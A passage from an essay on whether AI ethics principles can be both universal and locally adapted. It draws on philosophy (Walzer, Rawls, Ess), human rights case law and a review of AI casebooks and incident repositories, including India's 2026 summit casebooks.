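*NormAd*, by Abhinav Rao and colleagues, comes closer to examining conduct. The researchers wrote roughly 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, based on country profiles in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. In a typical story, a guest does something at dinner, and a model has to judge whether the action is socially acceptable. Sometimes the model received the exact local rule, and sometimes only the country and a general value such as respect for elders.

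| What the model was given | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| The exact local rule | Under 82% | Over 95% |
| The country and a general value | Under 60% | Over 90% |

The lower row bears on AI principles because "respect elders" is about as general as "protect privacy". Models given such a value often still could not work out what it required in a particular situation. They also did better with English-speaking cultures than with those of poorer countries. In the upper row, the answer follows from a rule the model was given, so failures there are mostly failures of reasoning, and the much stronger models of late 2026 have probably eliminated most of them. Better reasoning helps less when a model's training data contains little about a place, or mainly what foreigners wrote about it.

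Etiquette is also easy to test, because questions about shoes or serving dishes often have one accepted answer. There is no such accepted answer on whether a mother should read her daughter's messages, even within one household. If researchers scored a model against what most adults in the country think, it could get full marks by always siding with the mother.

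## Can what is universal be separated from what is local?

A model that always sided with the mother would be wrong only if the daughter has a claim to privacy that doesn't depend on what most adults around her think. Most people believe that a few moral claims are like this, and that others, such as whether guests should take off their shoes, depend on where you are. AI principles seem to include both kinds, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the universal part from the local part.

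### Why agreement fades

Almost everyone would accept that a health chatbot should protect privacy, but many parents would reject a rule that a mother must ask before reading her daughter's messages. A principle that everyone accepts may be too abstract to decide any cases, and making it specific enough to do so may lead some people to reject it.

Medicine has the same problem. In *Using Implementation Science to Enact Specific Ethical Norms*, Shearer and Magnus distinguish aspirational norms, which people accept easily, from specific norms, which tell someone what to do. Everyone can agree that dying patients' goals for their care should be met. A hospital gets more guidance from a rule that doctors should complete an advance directive (a written record of a patient's wishes) with every patient, but more people will object to the rule.

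This tendency has exceptions. Nearly everyone condemns some specific acts, such as selling a kidnapped child, so a principle doesn't have to be vague to be widely shared.

### Human rights

Universalists hold that some moral principles apply to people in every culture. In AI policy they usually rely on human rights, as UNESCO did when it gave them priority over custom. Rights are meant to protect people whose own government or community mistreats them, so they would be of little use if they applied only where the community agreed. The philosopher Coeckelbergh, in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), adds that people share many needs, and that AI can worsen discrimination anywhere, even if the victims differ from country to country. He also discusses the theologian Hans Küng's proposal for a minimal global ethic of dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace.

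Coeckelbergh thinks this doesn't answer the objections of another philosopher, Pak-Hang Wong. Wong argues that Western countries have often set the human rights agenda, that people interpret the same right in conflicting ways, and that cultures that put the community first may not see individual rights as important at all.

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is right, and the history is more mixed than the complaint about Western countries suggests. P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948.

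Conflicting interpretations are a bigger problem for a designer. Under the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, children have a right to privacy, and parents have a right to guide them in a way that fits the children's growing abilities. For the shared phone, these rights together rule out giving a teenager no privacy, but they allow many arrangements between that and a PIN her mother doesn't know. Dignity is even less definite. Coeckelbergh cites a finding he made with Rueda and others that people had appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

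### Relativism, and what disagreement proves

Relativists hold that moral principles are valid only relative to a culture or a similar framework. On this view, the mother is right if her culture's norms permit what she did, and there is no further fact about whether those norms are correct. Relativism explains why moral codes vary so much, and many people value it as a corrective to the confidence of colonial governments.

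In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Ess (2020) raises three objections to relativism. Relativists contradict themselves when they argue that everyone should be tolerant because there are no universal norms. They also give up on a global ethics before trying to develop one. And if no norm is valid across cultures, people in a conflict may have no way to settle it except force.

The charge of contradiction works only against relativists who demand tolerance from everyone. A more careful relativist can say that tolerance is a value of her own culture, but then she has no argument to offer an intolerant culture. Relativists also have to say which culture counts when a person belongs to several. The daughter belongs to a family, a country, perhaps a religion, and a group of friends who would be horrified if their mothers read their messages. Members of the same culture can also disagree, as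 when Saudi women protested against the guardian service that Saudi officials ran.

Disagreement between cultures does not by itself establish relativism, although people often infer it. The philosopher James Rachels pointed out that people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, and some of them were wrong. Moral disagreements can also rest on different beliefs about facts. Two families might value the grandmother's privacy equally but disagree about a PIN because only one of them expects her to forget it. Similarly, Molotokienė (2026) writes in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence* that different practices may be different applications of a norm that both cultures hold.

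J. L. Mackie put the argument from disagreement more carefully. He thought the best explanation for deep differences between moral codes is that people approve of the way of life they grew up in, not that some people perceive moral truths more clearly than others. If so, disagreement is some evidence against universal moral truths. The strength of that evidence depends on how many disagreements would remain if people had the same facts, meant the same things by their words and lived in similar circumstances. Research on attitudes to AI has rarely tested this.

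Agreement doesn't prove universality either. For much of history, most large societies accepted slavery, and few people today would say that this made it right. An article from the United Nations University treats the overlap among AI ethics guidelines as a sign that cultures mostly make similar ethical judgements. They may, but the guidelines are poor evidence for it because their drafters borrowed from each other. Agreement would be stronger evidence if people who had little contact with each other, including those who stood to lose from the verdict, judged the same detailed case the same way.

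### Thin and thick morality

In *Thick and Thin*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994) recalled watching television footage of a 1989 march in Prague. The marchers carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and he knew at once what the marchers meant, although he knew little about Czech culture. They wanted politicians to stop lying to them, the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and party officials to lose their privileges. But when the marchers later argued about how to run a health system, they would draw on their own history and wouldn't expect foreigners to adopt their answers.

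Walzer calls what the foreign viewer recognises "thin" morality and what the Czechs argue about at home "thick" morality. He thinks morality is thick from the beginning, bound up with a particular language and history, and that the thin part becomes visible mainly in a crisis, when strangers recognise what someone is protesting against. This reverses the assumption of many philosophers that people start with a few universal principles and adapt them to local conditions. He also argues that "there is no neutral (unexpressive) moral language". If he is right, even a short international list of AI principles is partly in somebody's local idiom, and its drafters can't edit that out.

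Walzer (1989) had drawn a similar contrast in *Nation and Universe* between "covering-law" universalism, on which there is one correct way of life that all nations will eventually adopt, and "reiterative" universalism. He illustrates the second with a biblical passage in which the prophet Amos has God ask the Israelites whether he did not also bring the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. On this view, every people can have its own liberation, which need not look like any other's. A covering-law universalist about AI would expect every country to arrive at the same privacy rules, while a reiterative universalist would expect each country to work out its own and to recognise the others' rules as attempts at something similar.

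Walzer's account helps explain why people agree more easily about wrongs than about ideals. He notes that when Isaiah condemns "grinding the face of the poor", readers know that this is unjust without agreeing on what treating the poor justly would mean. Likewise, people can probably agree more easily that police should not use a health chatbot's records to hunt down dissidents than on the best privacy settings for a family. Governments' behaviour gives this some support. A Carnegie Council article (1996) pointed out that governments accused of slavery or arbitrary killing seldom admit it, and seldom defend it as part of their culture when they do. Arguments about culture come up mostly over other rights, and are often about how much priority those rights should have rather than what they contain.

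The drawback is that the thin part covers little. Most disputes about AI involve no tyrant or massacre, so Walzer would leave them to each society. The daughter's complaint against her mother, for example, would probably never be dramatic enough to make strangers in another country march in support. Liberal critics think Walzer trusts societies too much with the treatment of their own members.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

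John Rawls suggested that people could agree on political principles without agreeing on why they are right. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious believer might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist might support it because people should run their own lives.

The same could happen with the phone. A parent who follows al-Ghazali's rule against prying and a parent who thinks the messages belong to the daughter could both want the chatbot to hide them. A designer could build that feature without settling which parent has the better reason. But if the daughter posts about her drinking on a public page, where al-Ghazali's rule doesn't apply, the parents' different reasons may lead them to disagree about whether the chatbot should raise it.

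Ess associates overlapping consensus with a "modus vivendi", in which groups tolerate each other but have little real contact. This seems unfair to Rawls, who contrasted the two. For him, a modus vivendi is a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win, whereas people in an overlapping consensus support the principles on moral grounds and would keep to them even if their side took power. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a global AI agreement is a truce or a consensus, particularly when it is voluntary and easy for governments to keep. Rawls also developed the idea for citizens of a single democracy, and he relied on a much shorter list of rights when he wrote about relations between peoples.

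### Ess's ethical pluralism

Ethical pluralists hold that people can rightly understand and apply one shared principle in several ways, within limits. Ess bases his version on Aristotle's idea of *pros hen* ("towards one") meanings. A diet, a complexion and a person can all be healthy in different senses, but each sense refers to health. Ess argues that practices that look incompatible may likewise all refer to the same norm. He wants cultures to be able to connect through such a norm even if they don't share an interpretation of it.

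He developed the view while working on practical problems. At a series of conferences that began in 1998, he and his colleagues found that designers had built their own cultures' values and styles of communication into software that was then exported. He called this "computer-mediated colonization". He also helped write ethics guidelines for internet researchers in many countries. One of his examples is informed consent, which may work differently in cultures that emphasise individuals than in those that emphasise relationships.

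Someone still has to decide whether a practice is an interpretation of the shared norm. For this, Ess relies on *phronēsis*, Aristotle's term for practical judgement, which people acquire partly by studying examples of good and bad decisions. This is a reasonable account of how experienced people reason, but it doesn't help much when they disagree or when one of them is insincere. A ministry that read every message sent to a health chatbot could claim to honour privacy in its own way because it didn't let foreign companies see the messages. Ess says that his pluralism is at best a necessary part of resolving such conflicts and isn't sufficient.

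### Specifying "obtain consent" in two places

In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a more exact procedure called specification. You take a general norm and add clauses about who should do what, when, how, to whom and by what means. According to Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Richardson sets three conditions. Whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, at least when both are treated as having no exceptions. The added clauses must have real content and do more than make an exception. They must also be relevant to the original norm.

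Suppose a team wants to use people's conversations with a health chatbot to train a better one. The general norm is "obtain people's consent before using their health conversations". The team works in a city clinic, where patients have their own phones, and in a rural district, where families share phones and expect elders to approve any outside project. These are possible specifications for adults:

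| | City clinic | Rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees? | Each adult | Each adult, once the elders have approved the team's visit |
| When? | Before the first conversation | After a public meeting and before the team collects anything |
| How? | By reading a notice and pressing a button | By talking to a health worker, alone and in the local language |
| How can someone refuse? | By pressing "no" and using the chatbot anyway | By telling the health worker, who doesn't tell the elders or the family |

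The two procedures have little in common, but in both places every adult whose words the team uses has learned what the words will be used for, has agreed, and could have refused without losing the chatbot. A team that follows either procedure therefore also meets the general norm.

Now suppose that, to save time, the team lets the head of each household consent for everyone in it. This also adds a clause about who consents, but it fails Richardson's condition because it removes people from the original norm's protection. The team could use the grandmother's conversations without asking her, whereas the elders' approval only adds a step before she is asked. The 2016 guidelines for health research from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences make the same distinction. Under them, researchers should respect customs that require a community leader's permission, but that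 permission can never replace the individual's.

However, this result depends on how the team wrote the general norm. "People's consent" meant the consent of each person. Someone who thinks that health information belongs to the household would have written "obtain the household's consent", and a signature from the head of the household would then satisfy the norm. Specification keeps later rules faithful to the original norm, but it can't settle whether that norm should require consent from each person or from the household.

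Furlan also objects that there are usually many ways to specify a norm, and people need a further reason to prefer one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules always leave some doubtful cases, however detailed they are. Furlan goes further, doubting that any finite set of rules can capture what morality requires. He also thinks Richardson is inconsistent in saying that a specified norm both satisfies the original and changes its content. That seems too strong, because "visit your grandmother on Sundays" has a different content from "visit your grandmother", yet anyone who does the former also does the latter. The objection is more convincing when a specification settles a conflict between two norms, because it usually drops part of what one of them required.

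### Working out the norms together

Coeckelbergh thinks people should find common ground through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. He draws on Ess and on Rafael Capurro, another philosopher of information technology, who argued that no culture is complete by itself. The common ground could include human rights alongside other values. He also mentions Martha Nussbaum's minimum list of capabilities, such as living in good health, which societies can provide in different ways. He takes the idea that ethics is an experiment that never finishes from the American pragmatist John Dewey. Since nobody has much experience of living with AI, he argues, it helps to have ideas from many cultures to try out.

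For AI principles, this would mean involving people from different cultures in the drafting from the start, agreeing on a shared baseline, and leaving its interpretation flexible. Coeckelbergh's own example of a cultural difference is individual privacy in Europe and collective harmony in East Asia. If each participant comes to represent a region's supposed outlook in this way, the dialogue will reproduce stereotypes. The method also makes some universal assumptions of its own, because a fair dialogue requires people to be able to speak freely and on equal terms. A government that thinks husbands should speak for their wives would reject that rule before the discussion began.

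Coeckelbergh doubts that such a dialogue can succeed while nationalism is growing and countries describe AI as an arms race. As a fallback, he suggests that states could agree on minimal rules out of self-interest, as Thomas Hobbes thought people accept a government to escape constant conflict. But self-interest gives states a reason to ban only what threatens them. Such an agreement might limit AI weapons without protecting a woman whose own government monitors her.

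Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, rejects the choice between universal principles and separate local ones. Younas argues that cultures produce ethical ideas by engaging with each other, so people from different traditions should write the principles together on equal terms instead of translating finished ones afterwards. A shared principle of fairness, for example, might draw on theories of distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity. Younas compares the result to a mosaic in which each piece keeps its own character.

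Younas offers two kinds of evidence. First, many traditions have stories in which powerful non-human beings arrive and the story does not end in catastrophe, unlike much Western writing about AI. This shows at most that traditions differ, and one of the examples fits poorly, because Muslims traditionally regard the Dajjal as a great deceiver who will bring terrible suffering. Second, more than 100 AI ethics documents in a database called Linking AI Principles share themes such as fairness and privacy. Younas notes that many documents refer to or echo others and treats this as a sign of dialogue, but plain copying would produce the same similarities.

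A norm that neither side had before they met would be better evidence. Te Hiku's licence may be one, since it combines the Māori idea of guardianship with the legal form of a software licence. But a joint origin wouldn't make a norm right. For example, two traditions that both gave fathers authority over their daughters' correspondence could produce a rule that suited fathers in both places.

### Two opposite dangers

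People who write universal principles may mistake their own region's norms for everyone's. Weingarten, in *Bioethics as a western culture-bound syndrome*, argues that the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) reflect Western values and don't necessarily apply elsewhere. The same criticism applies to AI4People, whose list includes all four. Walzer describes how readily people who think they have the one true law dismiss other nations' histories as ignorance, and quotes Rudyard Kipling's verses on the English mission to govern.

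Governments can also cite culture to excuse abuse. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) identifies two ways of doing this. A government can say that the local culture lacks a value, for example that people there don't care about privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as approval of state intervention. Either claim might be true of many citizens, which makes it useful to officials who want to monitor them.

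In the 1990s, several Asian leaders argued that human rights were a Western imposition on societies that valued order and family. The economist Amartya Sen replied by examining Asian traditions. In a lecture published by the Carnegie Council (2001), Walzer credited Sen with showing that doctrines similar to human rights can be defended from within Asian cultures. This doesn't prove that most people in those cultures accepted such doctrines, but it does mean that a president who says "our culture rejects this" is taking one side in a local argument. It is therefore worth finding out whether the people who would lose from an appeal to culture also make that appeal.

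### The margin of appreciation

Judges have had to allow for local variation without giving governments unlimited freedom. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under a convention that now binds 46 countries. Since the 1970s, it has often given national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to decide how to protect a right or when to restrict it. The court usually allows more freedom where European countries disagree about a sensitive moral question, and less where they largely agree or where an important part of someone's identity or private life is at stake.

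The European Court of Human Rights allowed only a narrow margin of discretion in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the DNA of people who had never been convicted, one of whom was eleven when arrested. England, Wales and Northern Ireland were the only places in Europe that kept such material indefinitely, and the court found a violation of the right to private life.

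The European Court of Human Rights gave France wide discretion in *S.A.S. v. France* (2014). France had banned covering the face in public, and a young Muslim woman who sometimes wore a full veil complained that the ban violated her rights to private life and religion. She said that nobody had pressured her to wear it and that she would remove it for identity checks. The court rejected most of France's justifications. It found that a total ban was out of proportion to the security risk, and that a state could not use equality between the sexes to ban something that women themselves defended. But the court accepted that France could protect the conditions for "living together", since faces play an important part in social life. It upheld the ban by fifteen votes to two.

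The two dissenting judges found "living together" too vague to justify restricting a right. The majority had found no consensus among the 47 countries then under the convention, but the dissenters pointed out that 45 of them had no such ban, which looks like a consensus. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty and doesn't use the margin of appreciation, found that the same French law had violated the rights of two women.

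The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that the court should not defer to states when a majority restricts a minority, because the minority can't rely on national politics to protect it. *S.A.S.* fits his criticism well, because the court deferred to French culture as the French parliament described it, and the applicant was French too. Defenders of the margin reply that national authorities know local conditions better, and that a court with no police of its own would lose governments' cooperation if it imposed uniform answers on everything.

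Still, the method has features that AI rules could borrow. A government has to name the right it is restricting and give reasons, and an outside body checks them. The permitted variation can also have fixed limits. When an online service relies on a child's own consent to process personal data, the EU's data protection law sets a standard minimum age of 16, which each member state may lower to no less than 13. A health chatbot might therefore accept a fourteen-year-old's consent in one country and need a parent's in another, but no member state can let it rely on a ten-year-old's consent.

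### Telling an adaptation from a violation

These arguments suggest four tests for a local version of a principle: whether it still serves the principle's purpose, whether the people affected accept it, whether those who disagree can object or leave, and whether it keeps a protected minimum. The table applies them to the rural consent procedure, to a chatbot that alerts a relative when the grandmother stops taking her heart medicine, and to the Saudi guardian service.

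| Test | Rural consent | Medicine alert | Guardian messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Served, since each adult still decides | Depends on whether privacy was meant to protect her from relatives | Not served, if privacy includes freedom from relatives' control |
| Acceptance | The team asks each adult alone | The designers would have to ask her | Some women protested publicly |
| Objecting or leaving | Refusal is private and costs nothing | Possible if she can switch the alert off | Very hard under the guardianship rules |
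| Protected minimum | Kept | Probably kept | Not kept, if it includes equal treatment of women |

The rural procedure passes all four tests, and the guardian service does badly on all of them. The medicine alert might pass or fail, and a designer could make it more likely to pass by asking the grandmother and giving her an off switch. But each test depends on values that some people reject.

To apply the test of purpose, someone has to say what the principle is for. People who think privacy protects the individual and people who think it protects the household would reach opposite verdicts on the mother who reads her daughter's messages.

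The test of acceptance gives authority to what individuals say they want. But in a Confucian account of duty, a son owes his father discretion whether or not the son accepts the arrangement. Liberals also have reason to be wary of the test, because people who have never had much freedom may not want it. A woman who tells a researcher that she is happy for her husband to read her messages may mean it, may be afraid of him, or may never have considered an alternative. Asking her in private helps if she is afraid, but not if she has never considered an alternative.

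Philosophers disagree about how much a right to leave can justify. Chandran Kukathas argued that a liberal state should leave cultural communities largely alone as long as their members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that girls are often the least able to leave, because they may have less education, marry early and have nowhere else to live. The daughter could in theory get her own phone, but her parents would probably have to pay for it. Some people would also deny that leaving one's family or people is a remedy, because they see it as the worst of the possible harms.

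There is also no agreed list of what belongs in the protected minimum. Walzer's would contain little beyond protection from brutality and oppression, while UNESCO's extends to social scoring, and OpenAI's red-line principles are one company's attempt at a minimum for its own products. A longer list rules out more abuse but is more likely to include somebody's local preferences. Even a formal treaty may not settle what the minimum contains. Saudi Arabia ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women with a reservation that it isn't bound by any term that conflicts with Islamic law. Several European governments have formally objected that such a broad reservation is incompatible with the treaty.

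## What collections of AI cases exist, and what do they record?

To judge whether a local version of a principle is legitimate, people need facts about a particular place, such as whether the grandmother agreed to the medicine alert, whether she can switch it off, and who objected to it. Collections of cases might record such facts.

Most existing collections serve one of four purposes. Showcases promote good practice, usually through accounts by the people who built the system. Incident repositories record harm, mostly from news reports. Teaching collections give students difficult situations to discuss. Policy collections, including public registers, inform officials and citizens about the systems governments use. None of these purposes requires recording what people in a particular place take "privacy" or "fairness" to mean, so collections that include this information usually do so only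 incidentally.

### India's six casebooks

In February 2026, the Indian government released six casebooks at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where AI companies also promised to test their models in more languages and cultures. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, worked with the World Health Organization on the health casebook, the International Energy Agency on energy, UN Women on gender, the state of Maharashtra on agriculture, and Indian organisations on education and accessibility. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, writes in a foreword to IndiaAI Mission's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026) that he wants readers to adapt these successes to their local contexts, so it is fair to check whether the cases contain enough information for readers to do that.

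Both the education casebook and its instructions to applicants are public. IndiaAI Mission's *Casebook On Real-World Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Education Submission Guidelines* allowed people anywhere in the world to submit a case between 8 and 25 December 2025, if the system was already in use and was successful, scalable, inclusive, ethical and impactful. Applicants therefore had to present the system as ethical before describing any ethical questions it had raised, and they had little incentive to mention objections from parents or teachers.

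Each applicant wrote an abstract of up to 200 words and a case of up to 800. The case had to cover the background, seven aspects of the system, successes and challenges, lessons learned and a conclusion. Dividing the 800 words evenly would have left about 70 for each topic. One of the seven aspects was "Ethics & Governance", which combined safety, ethical considerations and data governance. Another was inclusion, or how the developers had made the system relevant to its audience and able to work where resources were scarce. A separate note of up to 100 words covered data governance, including consent, child protection and data sharing.

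The organisers received 271 submissions and chose 36, or about 13%. Two Indian non-profits, Central Square Foundation and EkStep Foundation, screened the submissions, and an evaluation committee that included the ministry for skills made the final selection. The scoring criteria included data protection, inclusion, reach and evidence of impact. Local adaptation counted under inclusion, but only as a way of making a product accessible. An app that worked in Marathi on a cheap phone could score well on inclusion even if its developers had never asked Marathi-speaking parents what they thought about privacy.

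The printed entries are about two pages long and have fewer headings than the template:

| What applicants had to write | Closest heading in the printed entry |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Summary |
| Background and context | Context; Challenge |
| Solution, deployment, scale, users and impact | Solution & Impact |
| Ethics and governance | None |
| Inclusion | None |
| Successes and challenges; lessons learned | None |
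| Note on data governance | None |

In the printed version, "challenge" mostly means the educational problem the product addresses, not the obstacles the developers faced. Some of the ethics material remains, usually as a paragraph near the end.

### What the education entries say about ethics

In most of the entries below, that paragraph lists safeguards. BharatGen Yojaka, for example, records Indian pupils speaking English and suggests a mark, which a teacher must approve. Its developers replace pupils' names with anonymous identifiers, delete recordings after grading, log every automated decision and follow India's data protection law on consent. These precautions are sensible, but they would be much the same in another country, such as Finland. The entry also seems to combine two products, since its background section describes a tool for planning lessons.

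Darsel's entry gives more evidence of local adaptation. This non-profit sends maths questions over WhatsApp and Telegram to more than 350,000 students in India, Jordan, Nigeria and elsewhere, so children can practise on an ordinary household phone. It relies on "parental or school consent obtained through government partnerships". Places tend to differ on whether a school may consent on a child's behalf, and Darsel has evidently settled the question in more than one way, but the entry doesn't specify where schools consent instead of parents, or why. The safeguards it lists, such as encryption and restricted access to data, protect children from outsiders but don't stop an older brother who picks up the phone from seeing which sums his sister got wrong.

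Two other products involve families. Top Parent, an Indian app that helps parents teach young children, works on shared devices, and its entry presents sharing as a practical constraint, like slow internet. Luma Learn, a WhatsApp tutoring service that operates in several African countries, gives learners, parents and teachers accounts with different permissions. Its entry doesn't explain how much of a teenager's conversation a parent can read, but it does say that the service follows South African and Angolan rules on where companies must store data.

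EIDU, which works in Kenyan pre-primary schools, uses a language model to draft plans for extra reading lessons for children who are falling behind. Teachers in a 12-week pilot at 40 schools approved 91% of the plans. The entry doesn't include their reasons for rejecting the other 9%, which might have shown where the model's suggestions didn't suit Kenyan classrooms.

The clearest ethical decision is in the entry on SocraticAI, a programming tutor at Ashoka University in India that gives students hints instead of finished code. Its designers wanted lecturers to know how students were using it, but didn't want to set up "adversarial monitoring systems". These aims conflicted, so they showed lecturers patterns across the whole class and kept individual students anonymous. Students could choose whether to take part, but the entry doesn't record what they thought of the arrangement.

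The entries mention culture mostly in descriptive phrases. Teachers who make learning games with Chimple, another Indian platform, check them for "cultural sensitivity", but there is no example of a game they changed. Technovation, which teaches girls to build AI projects, says it needed a "culturally adaptable" programme and draws on experience in India, Nigeria and Honduras. Its entry doesn't describe anything it did differently in Honduras.

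### The gender and health casebooks

The organisers of the gender casebook used a stricter procedure, selecting 23 submissions, about one in ten. The ministry counted 233 submissions from more than 50 countries, according to IANS's *Govt launches casebook on AI and gender empowerment* (2026), while UN Women's *Real-World Impact of AI and Gender Empowerment* (2026) gives 235.

According to IndiaAI Mission's *Real-World Impact of AI and Gender Empowerment* (2026), the selected systems operate in nine countries. Five outside reviewers assessed the abstracts without knowing who wrote them, and also made the first assessment of the full cases. A committee from two Indian ministries and UN Women made the final choice. The ministry called this committee independent, but its members came from the organisations behind the casebook, so the term fits the outside reviewers better.

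Contributors to UN Women's *Casebook on Real-World Impact of AI in Gender Empowerment* (2026) had to document data protection, measures against bias and ways of holding someone accountable. The education casebook's scoring criteria covered ethics more narrowly, naming only privacy, consent and child protection. UN Women also warns in its casebook that irresponsible use of AI can amplify existing bias.

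The first case in the book is AtenIA, from Peru, which combines an illustrated book with an AI mentor that encourages girls to consider careers in science and engineering. Its author, Nataly Vasquez Alzamora, argues that cultural stereotypes present the country's main industries as masculine. The share of participants who intended to pursue such a career rose from 9% to 76% after they used AtenIA. The developers set out to change part of the local culture. This resembles the kind of translation Merry described, in which an imported right can still challenge what people already think.

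The health casebook let contributors write the most. Under the call in Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and WHO Partner to Spotlight Real-World AI Health Breakthroughs* (2025), applicants first sent abstracts of up to 250 words. Shortlisted applicants then wrote chapters of 2,500 to 3,000 words on the system, its deployment, ethical considerations, impact and lessons. These chapters are three times the length of an education case, which is long enough to explain at least one disagreement properly.

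The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, received 234 submissions from 32 countries for a showcase similar to India's, according to ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*. Reviewers scored them on clarity, justification, fit with the programme's goals and a set of metrics. One title in ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) describes a social protection platform "for Global Adoption", which suggests that organisers and applicants hope the systems will spread to other countries. A system that needs large changes from one country to another is harder to present this way.

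### The Global AI Impact Commons

Governments at the New Delhi summit also backed the Global AI Impact Commons, a digital repository that opened with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries. Their declaration describes it as a voluntary way to help countries adopt and replicate successful uses of AI.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Carnegie India, gives the most detailed account of the collection. Every story follows a standard format that lists outcomes, partners, measures of impact and replicability, meaning the technology, money and staff that another country would need to repeat the project. Singh and colleagues argue that this lets officials compare how similar systems performed in different places.

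Their main example is Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit whose software transcribes court proceedings. Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025) reports that the software was used in more than 4,000 courtrooms in nine Indian states by October 2025, and that randomised trials found judges two to three times as productive with it. The state of Kerala made the software compulsory from November 2025, and the organisation was expanding to Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia. According to the Commons entry, the system should transfer well to African courts, where pilots are under way, because those courts share a common-law history with India's and the software needs few resources.

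Both reasons are about whether the software will work. Courts with a common-law history have similar procedures and paperwork, so a transcription tool built for one should be useful in another. But people in Accra and Kochi could disagree about who may read the transcript of a family dispute, or whether a witness may ask for the software to be turned off. Nigeria also has customary and Islamic courts, where people may have different expectations than in its common-law courts. An official would learn from the replicability fields what to buy and whom to hire, but not which ethical questions to reopen.

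This success story also contrasts with the general state of AI in Indian courts. *AI for Justice* (2026), a study by the Indian research organisation DAKSH, finds that their use of AI is ad hoc and poorly documented. Most projects are pilots in translation or transcription, and courts disclose little about the suppliers, how they handle data or how anyone checked the results. Many courts can't assess whether the technology is making them more efficient. Adalat AI may well be an exception, given its trials, but the Commons exists to publish exceptions, so its cases don't show how courts typically use AI.

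Singh and colleagues recommend adding "failure stories" about systems that missed their goals, harmed people or shut down. They also warn that the Commons will become unreliable unless it has permanent staff and funding to check new entries and update old ones. They disclose in a footnote that Carnegie India advised the working group that created the Commons and contributed to the collection. This stake in the project is a reason to give their praise somewhat less weight, but it makes their call for failure stories more striking.

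### Records of harm

Incident repositories already collect reports of AI failures. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by an American non-profit, and AIAAIC, which the British communications consultant Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. Anyone can report an incident to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to publish. The evidence is mostly news coverage, so a harm that no journalist noticed is unlikely to appear.

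In a scoping review, which maps what exists without grading its quality, Knight and colleagues examined how repositories of AI cases deal with ethics. They checked 25 repositories and extracted the case schemas of 14, including collections from India, Chile, Latin America and Africa. They recorded most of the details in early 2023. They left out collections published as a single PDF, so India's casebooks would not have qualified.

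They judged the schemas by a standard of concepts, perspectives and relations. A case about the shared phone that met this standard would name the concepts at stake, such as privacy and safety. It would describe the mother's and daughter's perspectives and explain where their priorities conflict. It would also relate the case to others, such as a school reading pupils' messages, and point out which differences matter.

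| Element | What the 14 schemas contained |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Ten had fields for harms, benefits or similar issues; four had none. Only one, from the Japanese company Fujitsu, explicitly mentioned ethics |
| Perspectives | None recorded what different people thought, or where principles conflicted |
| Relations | Twelve had links to further detail or related cases, but none showed which similarities and differences mattered |

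A repository without a field for ethics can still contain ethical material, either in a case's text or in a linked article, but readers can't search for it. To find every case in which people disagreed about the meaning of fairness, they would have to open the cases one by one. The OECD's incident monitor, which started later in 2023 and gathers cases automatically from the news, tags incidents with the principles they involve. The tags make privacy cases easier to find, but they don't record how anyone involved understood privacy.

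Eight of the repositories held about 2,000 cases in total, and Knight and colleagues looked more closely at 100 about education. Only three dealt with AI for teaching and learning itself, such as software that adapts to each pupil. Most were about admissions, exam security, attendance and other administration. The researchers then read the material on seven cases of algorithms that evaluated or assigned teachers, six American and one Italian. Transparency came up in six of the seven cases and privacy in only one.

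Several of these systems scored teachers by their students' test results and adjusted the scores for the students' backgrounds, so that teachers in poor districts would not look worse than they were. Officials adopted this adjustment to be fair, but only one of the reports mentioned that. The rest focused on teachers who were harmed by bad scores and often had no way to challenge them. The officials wanted a fair comparison and the teachers wanted a fair procedure, but most readers of these cases would learn only that something unfair had happened.

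The AI Incident Database could help record local interpretations because it lets different groups classify the same incidents using their own categories. Its designers didn't want to impose a single scheme. A Māori organisation, for instance, could in principle label every incident in which a company took a community's data without the community's authority, including incidents that other groups had filed under copyright or hadn't considered harmful. The database would then hold both groups' interpretations of the same incident.

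### Teaching cases

Teaching cases are better at showing different people's perspectives. Academics and practitioners at Princeton University wrote a set of fictional cases based on real technologies. According to Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics' *Case Study Methodology*, each case is five to ten pages long and moves between the viewpoints of different people, so that readers think about incentives and circumstances instead of looking for a villain. Short discussion questions interrupt the story to give readers time to think about it.

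This meets much of the standard that the 14 repositories failed. A student who has followed a conflict from several sides will probably understand it better than one who has read a list of safeguards. But the characters are invented. If a fictional grandmother says that privacy belongs to the household, readers learn only that somebody could hold that view, not that anyone does. An author who wants each character to represent a culture can also easily fall back on the "trait list" that Kleinman criticised.

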